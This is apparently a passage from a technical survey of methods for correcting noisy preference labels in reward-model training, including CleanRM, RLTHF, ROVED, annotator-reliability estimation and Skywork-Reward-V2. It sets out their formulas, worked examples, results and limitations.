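Trusted labels can reveal a pattern of errors that the reward model has already learned. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of them to estimate how likely each of the other labels is to be wrong. The method works on labels for single answers, such as a thumbs up or down, not comparisons.

For each answer, a small network predicts two error rates. One, μ, is the chance that a good answer gets a "bad" label, and the other, ν, is the chance that a bad answer gets a "good" one. If r is 1 for a "good" label and 0 for a "bad" one, the corrected label is

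(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3. A "good" label then counts as 1.17 and a "bad" one as −0.5. A truly good answer gets a "good" label 90% of the time, so its corrected label averages 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1. For a truly bad answer, the average is 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.

The method estimates error rates by comparing the corrected labels with the clean set. It matches the two collections in the way that gives the smallest total mismatch, which is larger when matched answers differ in label or content. Training adjusts the predicted error rates to reduce this mismatch. For example, if the corrected labels on sympathetic answers average 0.4 while clean labels on similar answers average 0.7, the method has to change its error rates for sympathetic answers. It then trains the reward model with a version of Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss that uses separate error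 rates for each answer.

The researchers kept 5% of the labels in three public datasets clean and added errors to the rest. The table shows R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means a model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
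| CleanRM with a single error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best rival without clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Best rival with clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating a separate error rate for each answer helped a lot. The clean labels themselves helped less, since the best rival method without them did almost as well as the best rival with them. CleanRM also led to safer policies. On HarmBench, which tests how models respond to harmful requests, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model scored 0.794 for safety when trained on CleanRM's scores, 0.749 with the best rival's scores and 0.665 without correction.

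For HelpSteer, 5% of the data is roughly 1,800 labels. On UltraFeedback, improvement levelled off at about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data. Even with 1% of the data clean and a 20% error rate in the rest, R² stayed above 0.47. At a 5% error rate, adding clean labels made almost no difference.

The theory behind the correction needs strong assumptions. For every answer, μ and ν must sum to less than one. If annotators call nearly every long answer good, μ might be 0.05 and ν 0.9. The correction divides by 1 − μ − ν, which is then only 0.05, so small errors in the estimated rates have large effects. The proof that the corrected loss is right on average also assumes the error rates are known exactly. To show that the method can find these rates, Pan and colleagues assume that every answer has both good and bad answers similar to it, and that the method matches only similar answers.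 With 1,800 clean labels spread over many subjects, some answers will have no close match.

The experiment used simulated errors, with probabilities that depended on the scores of a model trained on the original labels. "Clean" means only that the researchers left the labels unchanged. UltraFeedback's original labels come from GPT-4, so the experiment can't show whether the method would remove GPT-4's own biases.

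### Sending the hard cases to people

When pairs are chosen at random to receive reliable labels, many of those labels only repeat what the cheap annotator already got right. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for pairs that an AI annotator probably got wrong and sends those to people.

An AI model first labels every pair, and a reward model learns from the labels. The method then ranks the pairs by how far the reward model scores the AI's chosen answer above the rejected one. Near the top, the scores strongly support the AI's labels. At the very bottom, the scores contradict the labels so strongly that the method reverses the labels without human review. People label the pairs just above that point, where the scores give little support to the AI's choice.

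The next reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated four times, and from AI labels near the top of the ranking. A setting called the back-off ratio determines how many of the doubtful AI labels to leave out. It stays at 60% for the first three rounds, then falls to 40%, 20% and 10%. The early labels contain many errors, so a smaller, cleaner dataset works better. As the labels improve, the method can use more of them, and the reward model benefits from the greater variety.

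The researchers tested this on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset and on comparisons of Reddit summaries. With GPT-4o's labels alone, the reward models predicted the reference preferences 74.7% and 78.8% of the time. Human labels on 6% and 7% of the pairs raised these figures to 89.6% and 88.0%. On the helpful and harmless dataset, each of these human labels improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a human label on a randomly chosen pair. Checking random pairs helps little because most of their labels are already right. If the AI is wrong on 25% of pairs, checking a random 6% corrects only 1.5% of all labels.

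The human labels had almost no effect without the other parts of the method. The table shows reward-model accuracy after five rounds that started with labels from GPT-4o mini, a weaker annotator.

| Version | Helpful and harmless | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, but no repetition or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
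| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without repetition or back-off, a much larger number of AI labels, many of them wrong, dilutes the effect of the few human labels. Repeating the human labels eight times instead of four also gave worse results, probably because the reward model overfitted to them. Collecting the human labels over several rounds rather than all at once improved accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points.

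The method worked on a random quarter of the dataset, and people labelled about 24% of that quarter, which gives the 6% figure. That 24% is close to the share of labels the AI got wrong. A final reward model then labelled the rest. The researchers didn't test a reward model trained only on the same number of human labels, so it isn't clear how much the AI labels contributed.

The reference preferences may also have made the task easier. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of the labels in one dataset and 20% in the other. They then used the resulting labels as ground truth in place of new human answers. By construction, these labels follow patterns that a reward model can learn, and real annotators would be less consistent. However, policies trained on the altered labels won more often than policies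 trained on the originals (55.7% versus 51.0% on the helpful and harmless dataset), which gives the relabelling some support.

RLTHF is probably weakest when the AI makes the same error consistently. If the AI always prefers padded answers, the reward model learns to do the same, and those pairs rise to the top of the ranking, where users check only a small sample, less than 0.1% of the data. This sample could reveal that the AI has misunderstood the whole task, but it could easily miss a bias that affects only some pairs.

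### Fewer labels for robot tasks

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way for simulated robot arms. Its method, ROVED, gets its cheap labels from a small model that scores how well an image matches a written instruction such as "open the door". ROVED adds up the scores over each clip and labels the clip with the higher total as preferred.

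ROVED then applies RIME's two cutoffs. It keeps the plausible labels, reverses the very implausible ones and sends some of the rest to a reliable annotator. In each session, it labels 128 pairs and sends at most 32 of them to the annotator. The reliable labels train the reward model and adapt the small image model to the task.

On most tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many reliable labels. It saved 63.5% of them on pressing a button and 80% on opening a drawer. The adapted image model was also useful on related tasks. In the best case, ROVED needed 2,500 reliable labels to match PEBBLE's result from 25,000. When the reliable annotator was a large AI model, ROVED halved the number of queries to it, each of which took about five seconds, compared with less than a hundredth of a second for the small model.

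Part of the saving comes from the cheap labels themselves rather than from choosing which pairs to check. When Ghosh and colleagues sent randomly chosen pairs to the reliable annotator, the policy did worse than with the full method but could still beat PEBBLE given the same number of reliable labels. They didn't compare ROVED with RIME, so the results don't show how much the filter contributed.

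The image model, which serves as the cheap annotator, also has to keep learning. When the researchers stopped adapting it, or adapted it only with preference labels, success rose at first and then fell. Those labels covered early, poor behaviour, and the model judged later behaviour inaccurately. To prevent this, they also trained it to predict which action had led from one image to the next, which requires no labels.

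### Deciding whose preferences to check

An AI annotator can be accurate about most users and wrong about a few. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied how to divide human labels between users in that situation. A small AI model predicts each user's choices from a written profile, and three stronger models make their own predictions. If the small model gives an answer a probability p of being preferred and the stronger models give it an average probability m, the expected squared error of the small model's label is

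m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p²

Suppose the small model assigns 90% probability to a preference. If the stronger models also average 90%, the expected error is 0.09. If they average 40%, it is 0.49. When all the models predict an even split, it is 0.25. The method therefore gives priority to pairs where the small model is confident but the stronger models disagree with it. A rule based only on the small model's uncertainty would pass over these pairs.

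The method also gives more weight to users whose preferences the labels represent poorly. Label quality is on a scale where 1 is perfect, and in the main experiments a user with a quality of 0.6 counts about four times as much as one with a quality of 0.9. Users in a group chosen by the developer count double.

Policies trained on AI labels alone predicted users' preferences less accurately than policies trained on true labels alone. Using true labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of that gap. The method also did better than choosing those comparisons at random. However, the users and their preferences were synthetic, and the true labels came from the dataset. If the three stronger models share a misconception with the small one, the method will underestimate the error, and the comparison may not be sent for a human label.

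### Finding unreliable annotators without knowing the truth

If a developer records who supplied each label, it can estimate the reliability of each annotator as well as each label. A hundred choices by the same person can be enough to detect random clicking, whereas a single odd choice is weak evidence of it. If the correct labels are unknown, the developer needs some other expectation of what a good annotator's labels look like.

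Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, create such an expectation by showing users answers from two unequal models. Chatbot companies already ask some users to choose between two answers. Users know best what they wanted, but they have little reason to choose carefully. If model A is better than model B, attentive users should prefer A's answers more often, while careless users should choose A about half the time. The chance that a user picks A is

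1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where μ is the share of pairs in which careful judges prefer A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 70% and a user picks A 60% of the time, η is 0.5. This has the same form as the earlier formula for random slips, with η in place of 1 − 2ε, so a user with η = 0.5 is equivalent to an annotator with a 25% error rate. By the squared rule, each of that user's labels is worth a quarter of a careful one.

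The method estimates the attentiveness of all users together. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users, combines that guess with each user's choices to estimate their attentiveness, η, then updates the guess and repeats. Developers can then keep only the labels from attentive users, which improved the trained models in experiments.

The number of labels needed per user depends on how different the two models are. The gap between an attentive user and a random clicker reaches twice its standard error after about 25 labels if μ is 70%, and after about 100 if μ is 60%.

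Users' choices alone can't determine both μ and η. If a user picks A 60% of the time, A may be better in 60% of pairs and the user fully attentive, or A may be better in every pair and the user's attentiveness only 0.2. The user's labels would be worth 1 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and the same for all users, and suggest estimating it from a few tens of expert labels. With 50 labels and a true μ of 70%, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points, about a third of the 20-point gap between μ and 50%. An error in μ changes every user's estimated attentiveness by the same factor, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

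The model doesn't use the content of the answers, so a bias can appear as attentiveness. If A's answers are longer, a user who always picks the longer one will appear very attentive, and a careful user with unusual tastes may appear careless.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on most annotators being right. It fits one reward model for everyone and gives each annotator a trust value α. This value multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula, as β does for B-Pref's scripted teachers, but it can also be negative. If one clip's reward is one point higher than the other's, an annotator with α = −1 picks it only 27% of the time. Training raises α when an annotator's labels agree with the reward model, moves it towards zero when they are unrelated to the model's rewards, and makes it negative when they consistently disagree. Annotators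 don't need to judge the same pairs, because the shared reward model connects their labels.

A negative α lets the developer use labels that a filter would throw away. By the squared rule, an annotator who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is wrong 10% of the time, provided the developer knows to reverse the labels. An annotator could be wrong that often if they misread the instructions and click on the worse option every time.

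The labels alone can't show which annotators are reliable. If every reward and every α changes sign, the predicted probabilities stay the same, but a policy trained on the reversed rewards would learn the opposite of what the developer wants. Hosseini and colleagues designed their training procedure to favor the majority of annotators. In simulations where most annotators were reliable, it produced the right sign about 99% of the time. On four simulated control tasks, it did better than PEBBLE and RIME.

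A few trusted comparisons could replace the assumption about the majority. If a reward model with the right sign agrees with trusted labels 90% of the time, the majority of five such labels will identify the right sign 99% of the time. But a single trust value can't describe an annotator who is careful about facts but biased towards long answers. If most annotators have that bias, the method may give too little weight to the few who don't.

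### Human checking across 40 million pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied human checking to a much larger dataset of 40 million preference pairs, which they curated in two stages. In the first stage, people verified the labels on a small part of the data, and language models labelled similar pairs using the verified examples as a guide. The second stage used no new human labels and automatically checked the remaining pairs for consistency with reward models, including one trained on the human-verified data. The researchers then trained eight reward models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, on the 26 million pairs they kept.

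In their ablations, adding uncurated pairs brought little or no improvement, while adding curated pairs continued to help. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 carefully curated pairs from an earlier, 16-million-pair version of the dataset did better than the leading open reward models with 70 billion parameters. That result doesn't isolate the effect of curation, because the models differed in more than their data. The comparison between curated and uncurated pairs is more direct, but curation both corrects labels and removes pairs, so the improvement may come partly from leaving out pairs that have no clear answer.
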